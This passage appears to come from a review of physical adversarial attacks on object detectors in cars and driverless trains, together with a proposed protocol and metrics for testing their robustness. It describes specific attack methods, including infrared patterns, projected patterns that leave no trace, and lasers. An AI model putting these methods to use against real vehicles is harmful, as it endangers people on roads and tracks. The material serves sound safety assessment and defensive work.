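The attack used white-box access to the detector and combined four losses. The first rewarded reporting the wrong colour, the second kept the bounding box in the right place, and the third was total variation. The fourth penalised green pixels, because a patch with a large green area can make the detector report a second traffic light on the patch.

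The researchers first used a portable light from a construction site, photographed from 2 to 10 m away. A patch 45 cm wide failed to suppress the red light as the distance grew, while patches of 60 and 75 cm did about equally well. Adding the loss for the box position made the attack succeed in digital images. When printed, the same patch removed the red light from the output but did not make a green one appear. Digital tests can therefore mispredict the type of failure as well as its rate.

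Pavlitska and colleagues then used an automated research car in a closed test area. Its software combined several cameras with a map and earlier frames, and was much harder to fool than a single network. It discarded false detections of traffic lights and treated undetected lights as "unknown". Where two lights applied to the car, attacking one had no effect. At junctions with a single light, the patch barely lowered the confidence under a clear sky, but under cloud it sometimes made the software read red as green. When the attack succeeded, the car did not slow down for the red light.

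The evidence shows that such an error is possible, but not how often it would happen. The researchers judged the physical results by eye and gave no success rates or numbers of runs. The distances are also hard to reconcile, because the paper describes drives at 1 to 7 m from the light but reports reliable colour changes at "medium distances" and unstable ones below 7 m. An applicant whose train reads lineside signals could repeat the test on a closed track, but would have to count the frames and runs.

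### Infrared patterns

Many camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. A filter can block this light, but some makers of car cameras leave the filter out because it worsens vision in the dark. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues presented an attack on such cameras in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, at a security conference in February 2026. They shone an infrared lamp through a printed transparent film to cast a pattern of squares onto a traffic sign. The equipment cost less than US$50.

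The researchers used random search to arrange the squares. To make the pattern robust, they again averaged over simulated views, including views with motion blur or a slightly misplaced projection.

They made ten patterns for each kind of error and tried them outdoors, first with a stationary camera and then from a car that approached the sign from 30 m.

| Intended error | Stationary | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
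|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any sign read as another | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

Only the last row of the table is about a detector. The other rows are about a classifier that is given a cropped picture of the sign. The stationary figures are the share of the ten patterns that worked, while the driving figures are the share of video frames in which the attack worked, so the table doesn't show that movement helps the attack on speed limit signs.

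Daylight limits the attack. The physical tests took place with about 1,000 lux of light falling on the sign. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021) puts a sunny day at about 18,000 lux. In simulations by Zimmer and colleagues, raising the light from 10 to 5,000 lux cut the success rate for lowering a speed limit from 96.1% to 4.7% on one of two datasets. Hiding the sign had higher success rates at 5,000 lux, with 84.5% against a YOLOv8 detector and 56.3% against Faster R-CNN.

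A manufacturer can rule out most of this threat by confirming that its camera has an infrared filter. Without one, the attack matters most at night, at dusk and in tunnels. It is therefore relevant to metros, although all these trials used road signs.

### Projectors, lasers and radio interference

Lovisotto and colleagues used an ordinary projector to shine a visible pattern onto a stop sign. An attacker can switch the projector on for one vehicle and then off, so an inspector would later find nothing on the sign.

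The projector can produce only some colours on the sign, because its light mixes with the sign's own colour. Most projections onto a red sign still look reddish, and none can turn it black. The researchers therefore projected 27 colours onto the sign, filmed the results, and fitted a small neural network to predict what the camera will record. This model replaces the printability score in the optimisation.

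In dim light, the projection hid the stop sign in up to 99% of frames. Bright surroundings weaken the projection, as they do infrared. A 2,000-lumen projector adds about 2,000 lux to one square metre, about a ninth of the daylight on a sunny day.

Lasers can reach further. Pavlitska and colleagues cite two laser attacks on traffic-light recognition. In one, the attacker aims at the traffic light from up to 25 m away. In the other, the attacker aims at the car's camera, and has to track the moving car and synchronise the beam with the camera's line-by-line image readout.

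Electromagnetic interference disturbs the camera's electronics without changing the scene, so a bystander would see nothing unusual. A trial with printed objects can't reveal a camera's vulnerability to it. Manufacturers already test vehicles for immunity to radio interference, but with standard signals rather than ones chosen to mislead a detector.

### Damage as an attack

Scratches, rust and faded paint also change the appearance of a sign. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched for realistic damage that makes a classifier misread a sign. They trained an image generator on 4,529 pictures of signs, about half of them damaged. The generator turns a clean sign into a worn one, and a list of numbers controls the kind and extent of the damage. The attack varies these numbers at random until the classifier makes a mistake, trying up to 450 versions of a sign.

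Across eight classifiers, the attack succeeded on an average of 91% of the signs in one dataset and 93% in the other. In a study, 32 participants rated the images 3.66 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.17 for real signs and 1.66 for an attack that used simulated shadows.

These rates come from trying 450 versions of the damage, so they don't show how often weather damage, which isn't selected to fool a classifier, would do so. They also don't apply to detectors, which the researchers didn't test. The only physical evidence is a set of photographs of a printed 50 km/h sign, taken from several distances and angles. The classifier misread the sign in the examples shown, but the paper gives no success rate.

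An investigator who finds such a sign may be unable to tell whether the weather or a person damaged it, and so whether the safety team or the security team should handle it. A search like this is useful to both teams. It finds the worst realistic case for worn signs, which the safety team needs, as Otte and colleagues' search did for bad weather. It also shows the security team how inconspicuous an attack can be.

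### A protocol for physical trials

Before the trial, the tester should fix the threat model, the software version, the confidence threshold and the size of the network's input image. Making several patterns, as Zimmer and colleagues did, also helps, because a single pattern may work unusually well or badly.

The views simulated during optimisation have to cover the real ones in the trial, because a tester learns little about the detector when a pattern fails outside the range it was built for. Pavlitska and colleagues tilted their patches by up to 5° and multiplied the brightness by 0.4 to 1.6. Zimmer and colleagues allowed 35° of tilt but changed the lightness by only 20%.

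The tester starts with a **static grid**, a set of photographs taken from fixed positions, which makes it easy to repeat a measurement and find out which distance or angle matters. The grid should extend beyond the point where the vehicle has to start braking. With the brakes assumed earlier, a train at 25 km/h needs 34 m to stop, nearly three times the longest distance in Chen and colleagues' indoor grid.

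Tests for a train need to cover fewer viewing angles than tests for a car. Seen from the middle of the track, an object 2 m to one side appears at an angle of arctan(2/d), where d is the distance along the track in metres. That is 3° at 34 m, 11° at 10 m and 22° at 5 m. A reasonable test grid for a slow train could combine distances of 60, 45, 34, 20 and 10 m with three positions across the track and two light levels, giving 30 combinations. The tests use a dummy in place of a person.

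At each position, the tester photographs the object with the adversarial pattern and with each control, in random order and within a few minutes, so that a change in light, such as from a passing cloud, is less likely to bias the comparison.

**Drive-by runs.** The vehicle then approaches the object on a closed road or track, with the camera mounted where it will be in service. These runs add vibration, motion blur and automatic changes of exposure. The tester should record the distance for every frame, because an overall success rate doesn't show where the attack worked. A train approaching at 25 km/h from 60 m away records about 216 frames at 25 frames per second before it reaches the object, 94 of them before the point where it must start braking. An attack that works only in those 94 frames has a success rate of 44%, but the train starts braking too late.

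**Controls.** Each version of the object needs the same grid and the same runs.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Unmodified object | The detector would have missed the object anyway, because of distance, light or material |
| Random pattern of equal size in the same place | Any pattern covering that area would have had the same effect |
| Lamp or projector switched on without the pattern, for attacks with light | The extra light alone hid the object |

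The unmodified object should be made of the same material as the attacked one. Chen and colleagues set up a real, shop-bought stop sign beside their altered paper print. The network detected the real sign in every frame of all three drives, so distance and daylight can't explain why it missed the altered one. But this doesn't show how well the network would have detected an unaltered paper print. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* reports no runs with an unaltered sign, so some of the frames in which it counts the sign as "hidden" may be ordinary misses.

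To make the random pattern, the tester can cut the adversarial pattern into blocks and shuffle them. This preserves its colours and much of its coarse structure. Shuffling single pixels would produce fine noise, which blurs into an even colour at a distance and makes the control too weak.

Comparing an attack with a random pattern can change the conclusion. In Zimmer and colleagues' simulations, randomly placed infrared squares hid signs from the YOLOv8 detector in 67.4% of cases on average, compared with 98.3% after optimisation. Most of the effect therefore came from the infrared pattern itself, not from optimising it. In their physical tests, the network still recognised the sign under the lamp without a pattern, but the paper reports no physical test with a random pattern.

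Suppose that in 100 matched recordings the detector misses the unmodified dummy 2 times, the dummy with the random pattern 15 times and the dummy with the adversarial pattern 70 times. Of those 70 misses, 2 would have happened without a pattern, 13 are due to covering the dummy with a pattern of that size, and 55 are due to optimising the pattern.

If the random pattern had impaired the detector as much as the adversarial one, an attacker would need neither expertise nor knowledge of the network, which would raise the feasibility rating under ISO/SAE 21434. Graffiti or a patterned coat could also cause the same failure by accident, which would make it a problem for the safety team as well.

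## From a missed detection to vehicle behaviour

A detector that misses a pedestrian in some frames doesn't necessarily cause a collision. Other software combines its output over time, compares it with other sensors and maps, and decides whether to brake. Each of these steps can correct a missed detection or make it worse. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four production cars, and the attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern.

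### Confirming an object over several frames

A vehicle that braked for every detection would keep stopping for false alarms. Tracking software therefore links boxes that seem to belong to the same object across successive frames. It predicts where each known object should appear next and matches the new boxes to these predictions. It usually confirms an object only after several detections, and keeps a confirmed object for a short time if the detector loses it.

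Suppose the tracker confirms an object once the detector has found it in at least three of five frames. If the frames are independent and the recall per frame is p, the probability of confirmation is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵,

where the terms stand for exactly three, four and five detections. With a recall of 0.95, this gives 0.021 + 0.204 + 0.774 = 0.999, so the tracker confirms 99.9% of objects. If a patch lowers recall to 0.40, the sum is 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317, or 32%.

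Real frames are not independent, because successive frames show almost the same scene and a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, the detector finds the person either in every frame of an approach or in none. With a recall of 0.95, the tracker then fails to confirm the person in 1 approach in 20, compared with about 1 in 860 if frames were independent.

With a recall of 0.40, the same extreme case gives 40% for a single group of five frames, slightly better than 32%. But in two seconds at 25 frames per second, the tracker gets ten separate groups of five. If all frames were independent, it would have a 98% chance of confirming the person in at least one group. If the patch works for the whole approach or not at all, the figure stays at 40%. Recall per frame can't predict the result, so a tester should run the tracker on real sequences and count confirmed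 objects.

Attackers can also target the tracker itself, and Wang and colleagues cite research on such attacks. For example, an attacker might shift an object's box sideways for a few frames so that the tracker calculates a false speed for the object and predicts its position wrongly from then on.

### Published attacks on four production cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't say which four they tested, to protect the manufacturers. Of the tested cars, labelled C1 to C4, C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

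The researchers chose three hiding attacks that had already worked on printed signs against detectors they weren't built for. They came from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, *Seeing isn't Believing* and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5% of cases (63.5% in the original paper), 84.5% (originally 60.5%) and 98.7% (originally 98.8%). The team made each attack with YOLO v5 and again with Faster R-CNN, for both a stop sign and a 25 mph sign, which gave 12 patterns.

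The tests took place on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 m from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph (8 km/h), three times for each pattern. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. The cars displayed unaltered signs correctly in every run.

Two patterns hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs: the attack from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* built with Faster R-CNN, and the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* built with YOLO v5. Each attack failed on the same car when built with the other network. No pattern hid the speed limit sign from C2 or worked on the other three cars. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

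C2's stop-sign function was more vulnerable than the research detectors. One of the two successful attacks had a transfer rate of only 18.9% in its original paper. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or used an older network, but they could not inspect it. An assessor therefore can't infer one sign function's robustness from another's, even within the same car.

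The results have some limits:

- An attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. The researchers argue that more runs would change little, because the car gets many chances to detect the sign in each run.
- At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m. At 30 mph it takes less than four, so the system would have about a sixth as many frames in which to find the sign. The slow test favours the car.
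- The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This counts every car sold by all five brands, although the team tested one model from each of four.
- The researchers observed what the car displayed to its driver. They didn't test whether a car would have braked.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures may be that cars keep signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory every time until they had passed its position. Ordinary tracking keeps a lost object for no more than about three seconds.

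With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose a pattern never works in the far half of an approach and always works in the near half. Either kind of attack then succeeds in 50% of frames. But the car stores the real sign before the hiding attack starts to work, so hiding succeeds in 0% of approaches and appearing in 100%.

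The researchers propose two metrics to account for this. They divide the distance d over which the detector normally sees the sign into n equal parts and measure the attack's success rate per frame, f₁ to f_n, in each. The car drives at speed v and needs at least time t to store a sign, so it has d/(vt) chances to do so. The metrics are

SysHA = (f₁ · f₂ · … · f_n)^k for hiding and

SysAA = 1 − ((1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − f_n))^k for appearing,

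with k = d/(nvt). If there are five chances and the attack works in half of all frames throughout, SysHA is 0.5⁵, or 3%, and SysAA is 97%.

The team applied SysHA to the three hiding attacks on a printed stop sign over 30 m, both on the network each attack was built for and on six other detectors.

| Attack from | Own network, per frame | Own network, SysHA | Other detectors, per frame | Other detectors, SysHA |
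|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The attack in the first row has such a low SysHA because it hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m. The hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* looked stronger per frame than the appearing attack from the same paper, but the appearing attack scored much better at system level, with a SysAA of 87.6% on its own network and 64.2% on the others.

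SysHA is better for ranking attacks than for predicting how often they succeed. The tests showed only that t is at most one second, so the researchers averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. For an attack that works in 90% of frames over 30 m at 30 mph, SysHA is 79% if t is 1 second and less than 1% if t is 0.05 seconds. The formula also multiplies the chances of success as if they were independent, so it would underestimate how often a pattern succeeds if it works throughout some approaches and fails throughout others.

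Memory also can't fully explain why the attacks on the cars failed. C1 showed no such memory, yet it resisted all six stop-sign patterns. C2 was the only car that any attack fooled, even though it had this memory for both kinds of sign.

Tests on production cars give some support to the prediction about appearing attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested cars from two leading brands with patterns designed to make a car detect a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. Each car drove past the pattern ten times per scenario, and the researchers cleared the car's memory between runs. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

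### Why earlier tests on single cars succeeded

In two earlier studies, attacks fooled production cars, which seems to contradict the results of Wang and colleagues. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, drove an unnamed car around a test track in Israel at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of their printed speed limit signs fooled it, and those signs worked on almost every lap. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, a hiding attack and an altering attack on a 40 km/h sign both fooled a 2021 car.

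| Study | Cars | Type of attack | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues | 1 | Altering | The system reported the intended wrong limit or froze for about a minute |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 1 | Hiding, altering | The car did not display the correct limit |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | Hiding | The car did not display the sign in time |

The 40% is the success rate of Morgulis and colleagues' best candidates. They created about 1,500 patterns, showed them on a television screen to a camera 7 to 15 m away, and ran the images through a classifier that they hadn't used to make the patterns. They kept about 100 that fooled the classifier in more than 90% of views and chose by hand which of these to print. Before this selection, they had expected fewer than 5% of the patterns to work on the car.

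A real attacker could make the same selection and needs only one sign that works. The 12 patterns tested on the car park roof represent an attacker who prints the first result. To model a more persistent attacker, a tester should generate many patterns, filter them on networks other than the one used to build them, and try the best on the vehicle.

The studies also counted successful attacks differently. If the car didn't react to a sign at all, Morgulis and colleagues recorded a failed attack, because ignoring a suspicious sign can be a sensible response, while Wang and colleagues would have recorded a success. Memory also affects altering attacks differently. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, an altering attack on a speed limit sign only has to work in the last stretch before the car passes the sign.

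The evidence from the 2021 car is thin. The original team told Wang and colleagues that it had tried each attack only once. When Wang's team rebuilt the hiding attack, it failed on all four cars. These were different cars from the one in 2021, so the failure doesn't refute the earlier result, but it shows that success on one car is weak evidence that an attack works on cars in general.

### Fusion with other sensors and maps

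A vehicle with several kinds of sensor can combine their outputs, which engineers call fusion. A printed pattern changes an object's colours but hardly its shape, so a lidar should still measure a person who wears one. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the outputs. In the following example, a patch raises the camera's miss rate from 5% to 60%, the lidar misses 10% of people, and the two sensors fail independently.

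| Rule | People missed without an attack | People missed with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports a person | 0.5% | 6% |
| Brake only if both report a person | 14.5% | 64% |

If a detection by either sensor is enough to stop the vehicle, obstacles are harder to hide, but an attacker can cause a false stop by fooling just one sensor. Requiring both sensors to detect an obstacle prevents many false stops but makes obstacles easier to hide. Some systems instead pass data from all sensors to a single network. No simple rule then predicts the result, so the tester has to measure it.

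An attacker can also build an object that fools several sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) optimised the shape of a 3D-printed object so that a system using both camera and lidar fails to detect it and the car crashes into it. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several types of object and fusion algorithms. The researchers also printed the object and recorded it with real sensors. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), another team designed an object that targets radar as well. It has smooth metal to deflect the radar signal, a colour patch for the camera and reflective properties that disturb the lidar. The attack had a high success rate on a real test vehicle.

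These attacks refute the argument that nobody can fool all the sensors at once. But both hide an object the attacker made, and hiding a person this way would mean disguising her shape as well as her clothes. On a railway, the more obvious danger is an object on the track heavy enough to derail a train.

A car can use a map to identify a permanent stop sign that its camera has missed, but not a temporary one. The signs on the car park roof weren't on any map, so maps can't explain why those attacks failed. Wang and colleagues also searched the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign reading. For 12 of them, including all the brands they tested, they found no evidence that the system uses anything but the camera.

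### Testing the whole driving system

The planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed, ignores many objects because they aren't in the way, so missing one of them does no harm. Detecting an important object late can still be dangerous, since a car at 50 km/h travels another 14 m during a one-second delay.

To find out how an attack affects the vehicle's behaviour, a tester needs a closed-loop test, because the vehicle's response can't change the next image in a recording. In a closed-loop test, a simulator creates a camera image, the driving software responds, the simulated vehicle brakes or steers, and the next image shows the scene from the vehicle's new position. The tester can then count collisions and missed stops.

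*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the car park tests, tested published stop-sign attacks on a complete driving system. Against the detector alone, the best attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on average. But at speeds common on roads with stop signs, none of the attacks made the car run the sign.

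The researchers then designed an attack, SysAdv, that accounts for the rest of the driving system, and the rate of violations rose by around 70%. Tracking and planning had protected the car only because the earlier attacks ignored them. A test that counts tracking and planning as protection therefore has to include an attack optimised against the whole system.

In simulation and on a test track, a tester can find where an error disappeared by recording the output of every step in the same run: the detector's boxes, the confirmed objects, the fusion result, the planned path and the brake command. If only the tracker's confirmation rule stopped the error, a slightly stronger patch may get through. An outsider testing a production car sees much less, although Morgulis and colleagues read the sign system's output from the car's internal data network.

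Closed-loop tests should be easier for trains than for cars. Because a train's route is fixed, braking affects when the camera captures each view, but not the view itself. A tester could take a recording from a real train, add the attack, and skip or repeat frames to match the simulated speed. None of the published studies of attacks on tram and railway images included such a test.

### Planners without a separate detector

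In some newer driving systems, a single network turns camera images directly into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, June 2026) presents an attack on four of these end-to-end planners, all for cars despite the title.

The planners convert the images into a view of the scene from above and score a fixed list of up to 16,384 possible paths. The car takes the path with the highest score, and no further step checks that path for collisions. If a safe path scores 5.1 and a dangerous one 5.0, the attacker only has to shift the difference by just over 0.1 for the car to take the dangerous one.

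Picking the path with the highest score gives no useful gradient, so the attack replaces that choice with an average of all the paths, weighted by their scores. It uses projected gradient descent to push this average path towards driving on regardless of traffic, drifting sideways or braking abruptly. The attacker has white-box access and changes each colour value in the front camera's image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

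In a second test, the researchers pasted one patch over part of other vehicles in the images. The table shows the share of scenes in which the car caused a collision.

| Planner | No attack | Standard attack | New attack | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 9.1% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 29.8% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
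| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.7% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 8.0% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The "standard attack" is designed only to increase the error that the network was trained to minimise. It hardly changed GTRS-Dense's collision rate, but the car left the road in 10.7% of scenes, up from 1.0%. A tester who used only this attack and counted only collisions would have wrongly concluded that the planner was robust.

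The paper calls the patches physical, but nobody printed them. Its attack success rates are also misleading, because random patches counted as successful in 42% to 55% of cases over the full set of drives but hardly changed the number of collisions. The conclusion gives collision rates of up to 60.4%, but in the results table that figure is the rate at which one planner left the road. The highest collision rate is 50.7%.

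The collisions occurred in NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates each chosen path for a few seconds among recorded vehicles that don't react. A real car would choose a new path from the next image and might correct a brief error. The digital attack also took one to two seconds per image on the researchers' graphics card, too slow for live video.

An end-to-end planner gives the tester no boxes, so the tester cannot measure recall or mAP, or tell directly whether an attack hid a pedestrian or only made the planner choose badly. Instead, the tester has to compare collisions, departures from the road and near misses with and without the attack. This comparison needs many scenes, because some planners collide in about one scene in ten even without an attack. It also needs a random patch as a control, as tests with printed signs do.

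End-to-end planners also make approval harder. The EU rules for driverless vehicles require the vehicle to detect pedestrians and respond to them, but with an end-to-end planner the authority can observe only the response. A manufacturer could train the network to output bounding boxes as well, but would have to show that the planner relies on them.

### Protections in trains and cars

A train's strongest protections work independently of its camera. The signalling system detects which sections of track are occupied and keeps other trains out of them. On many lines, automatic equipment also brakes a train that exceeds its permitted speed or passes the point where it must stop. So even if an attack hides another train from the camera, the two trains should not collide. Cars have no comparable system to keep them apart.

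However, signalling usually doesn't detect people. Railways keep them off the track with fences, and some metros have doors along the platform edge. Some level crossings have their own obstacle detectors, which an attacker would have to fool separately. A train's fixed route also lets its software compare the camera image with earlier recordings of the same place, so a new poster beside the line stands out. This works less well for cars because streets change more.

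A car has more ways than a train to recover from a late detection. It can steer around a person, and at city speeds it can stop within a few car lengths, so a detection at close range may still be in time. At automation level 2 the driver can also step in, but at level 3 failing to detect a person does not trigger a request for the driver to take over. A GoA 4 train on open track cannot steer and has no driver, so a detection after the braking point usually comes too late to prevent a collision.

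Driverless trams would lack protections that cars and trains have. They cannot steer as cars can or rely on fences as trains can, and they often have no signals to keep them apart from other traffic.

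## Measuring and reporting robustness

A closed-loop test can show whether the vehicle would have hit someone, but most published results describe the detector alone. The same experiment can also produce very different figures depending on how the tester counts. For approval, the most useful figure is recall under attack for the objects that matter to safety, such as people on or near the track. The tester should measure it at the confidence threshold the vehicle uses and at distances where the vehicle can still brake in time. Other figures can supplement it, but each can mislead on its own.

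### When mAP holds up and a person disappears

Suppose a test set from a train's front camera contains 20 people, 20 cars and 20 signals. Nineteen of the people are on platforms and one is on the track. Without an attack, the detector finds everything and raises no false alarms. Attack 1 hides the person on the track and changes nothing else. Attack 2 shrinks the predicted boxes around all 20 people to their upper bodies, so that each has an IoU of only 0.45 with the true box.

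| | No attack | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, people | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Average precision, cars | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average precision, signals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| mAP | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| People without any box | 0 | 1, on the track | 0 |

Attack 1 could kill someone, but it lowers mAP by less than 0.02. With 199 people on the platforms instead of 19, the drop would be less than 0.002. Attack 2 lowers mAP far more, although the detector still draws a box around every person.

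The usual way of calculating mAP also includes boxes that the vehicle never uses. According to *Fluently Lying* (2026), a paper on measuring attacks against detectors, the standard evaluation counts every box with a confidence of at least 0.001, while YOLO detectors by default report only boxes above 0.25. If an attack lowers the confidence of the box around a person from 0.90 to 0.10, the box disappears from the output but can still contribute to mAP. mAP can also fall more sharply than the number of detections. In one of the paper's tests, the percentage drop in mAP was 63 percentage points larger than the percentage drop in detections, so many boxes remained but were wrong.

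A low mAP does not prove that objects disappeared. *BadDet+* (2026) studies backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with training images. An earlier attack of this kind cut mAP to 3.75% on the detector Faster R-CNN and 4.89% on the detector FCOS, but made objects disappear in only 44% and 29% of cases, respectively.

### What counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate usually leaves out objects that the detector misses anyway. *REAP* measures the share of signs detected without a patch that the detector misses once the patch is added. In a version of its benchmark that sorts signs into 11 classes by shape and size, Faster R-CNN missed 20.2% of signs without any patch. A patch of 10 by 10 inches (25 by 25 cm) had a success rate of 39.2%, but with the patch in place the detector missed 50.5% of all signs. A safety case needs this total miss rate, because a missed object is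 just as dangerous whether or not the attack caused the miss.

The result also depends on how the tester counts images with several people. If each image shows three people and the attack has an independent 50% chance of hiding each one, it hides at least one person in 87.5% of images and all three in 12.5%. *DETOUR* (2026), another paper on backdoor attacks, counts a hiding attack on a class as successful only if the detector finds no object of that class in the image.

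In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a metric for driving, the practical attack success rate (PASR). An attack on an image counts as successful if at least one person in it has no predicted box overlapping them at all. They argue that mAP and the usual success rate overstate what patches achieve, because a car would still slow down for a box around half a person.

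The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Cao and colleagues compared their patch with one from T-SEA, an earlier method. They made both patches using YOLO v3 and tested them on seven other detectors with everyday photographs from the COCO dataset.

| Metric | T-SEA | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| mAP under attack | 47.8% | 24.3% |
| Usual attack success rate | 47.0% | 55.4% |
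| PASR | 38.9% | 31.6% |

By mAP, the new patch is much stronger, but T-SEA makes people vanish completely in more images.

PASR also has weaknesses. If a box around one person slightly overlaps someone next to her whom the detector has missed, PASR counts both as found. It also counts partial boxes, which can be dangerous. Some software estimates how far away a person is by treating the lower edge of the box as the position of her feet. If the box ends at her waist, 0.9 m above the ground, and the camera is 2.5 m high, the software places her at 2.5 / (2.5 − 0.9) = 1.56 times her true distance. It would place a person 34 m away at 53 m, and a train at 25 km/h may then start braking too late.

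In crowded scenes, counting by image makes an attack look stronger. If a patch has a 5% chance of hiding each person, an image with five people has a 23% chance of having at least one hidden and so counting as a success. This may explain why patches of random noise reached a PASR of 16% to 23% in Cao and colleagues' tests. On seven of the eight detectors, PASR was higher than the usual success rate for the same random patches, even though its rule for each person is stricter.

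A tester can avoid these problems by counting people instead of images and reporting both how many have no box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and how many have no overlapping box at all. The difference is the number of people whose only overlapping boxes have an IoU below 0.5, and a test of the whole vehicle can show whether it brakes for them.

Appearing attacks need a different rule. *DisPatch* (2025) uses one from APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches. An attack succeeds if the detector reports a false box with a confidence over 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.1 with the patch. Unless the attack targets a particular class, any class counts, so a patch detected as a kite is a success even though a train would not brake for a kite. For a safety case, the tester should count only false objects that would make the vehicle brake. *DisPatch* also calculates mAP with the patch as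 the "true" object, so a lower mAP is better for the defender.

### Size of the perturbation and distance

Another way to measure robustness is to find the smallest perturbation that hides each object. Suppose an attack hides four of five people, at ε values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06, but the detector still finds the fifth at 0.10, the largest value tested. The average over the four successes is 0.028. If the manufacturer then improves the detector so that it also finds the fourth person at 0.10, the average over the remaining three falls to 0.017, which makes the improved detector look less robust. The average of 579 changed pixels in the study of high-speed rail images has the same flaw.

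Reporting recall at several values of ε is better. In the example, recall before the improvement is 80% at ε = 0.01, 40% at 0.02 and 20% at 0.06. For a printed patch, the tester can report recall at several patch widths in metres. Either way, the results are only an upper limit on the detector's robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed with a smaller change.

Evaluations also have to report attack success by distance. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 kinds of patch from 3, 6 and 9 m away. Average precision for detecting people rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 m, so the patches became less effective with distance.

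Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, made measurements of patch robustness easier to repeat by showing the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, so that every pattern appeared in the same position and light. Between 2 and 9 m, the detector's score for the cut-outs generally fell with distance even when the screen was blank or showed random noise. The patches' effect also mostly weakened with distance, but with large, irregular spikes. Each distance therefore needs its own control, and a smooth curve through a few distances may miss the one where a patch is most effective.

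Bagley and colleagues report the detector's average confidence score, which is useful for comparing patches but not enough for a safety case, because it doesn't show how often the detector misses a person. If the confidence threshold is 0.5, the detector still finds a person whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 but misses one whose score falls from 0.55 to 0.45. Neither study took measurements at distances beyond 9 m, although a train at 25 km/h needs 34 m to stop.

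Cao and colleagues also measured the longest time a person stayed undetected. They started 20 m away and drove at about 7 km/h towards a person with a patch on a sheet of A4 paper on their chest. The detector, YOLO v4-tiny, missed the person for 2.3 seconds without a break, compared with 0.17 to 0.40 seconds for three other patches. This measure is useful because tracking software can bridge short gaps in detection but not long ones.

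At 7 km/h, the 2.3-second gap in detection covered only about 4.5 m, and it came at the end of the approach. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 m to stop, so a detector that fails only in the last 4.5 m fails after the car should have started braking. The tester should report where the longest gap begins and ends as well as how long it lasts.

### The worst case over several attacks

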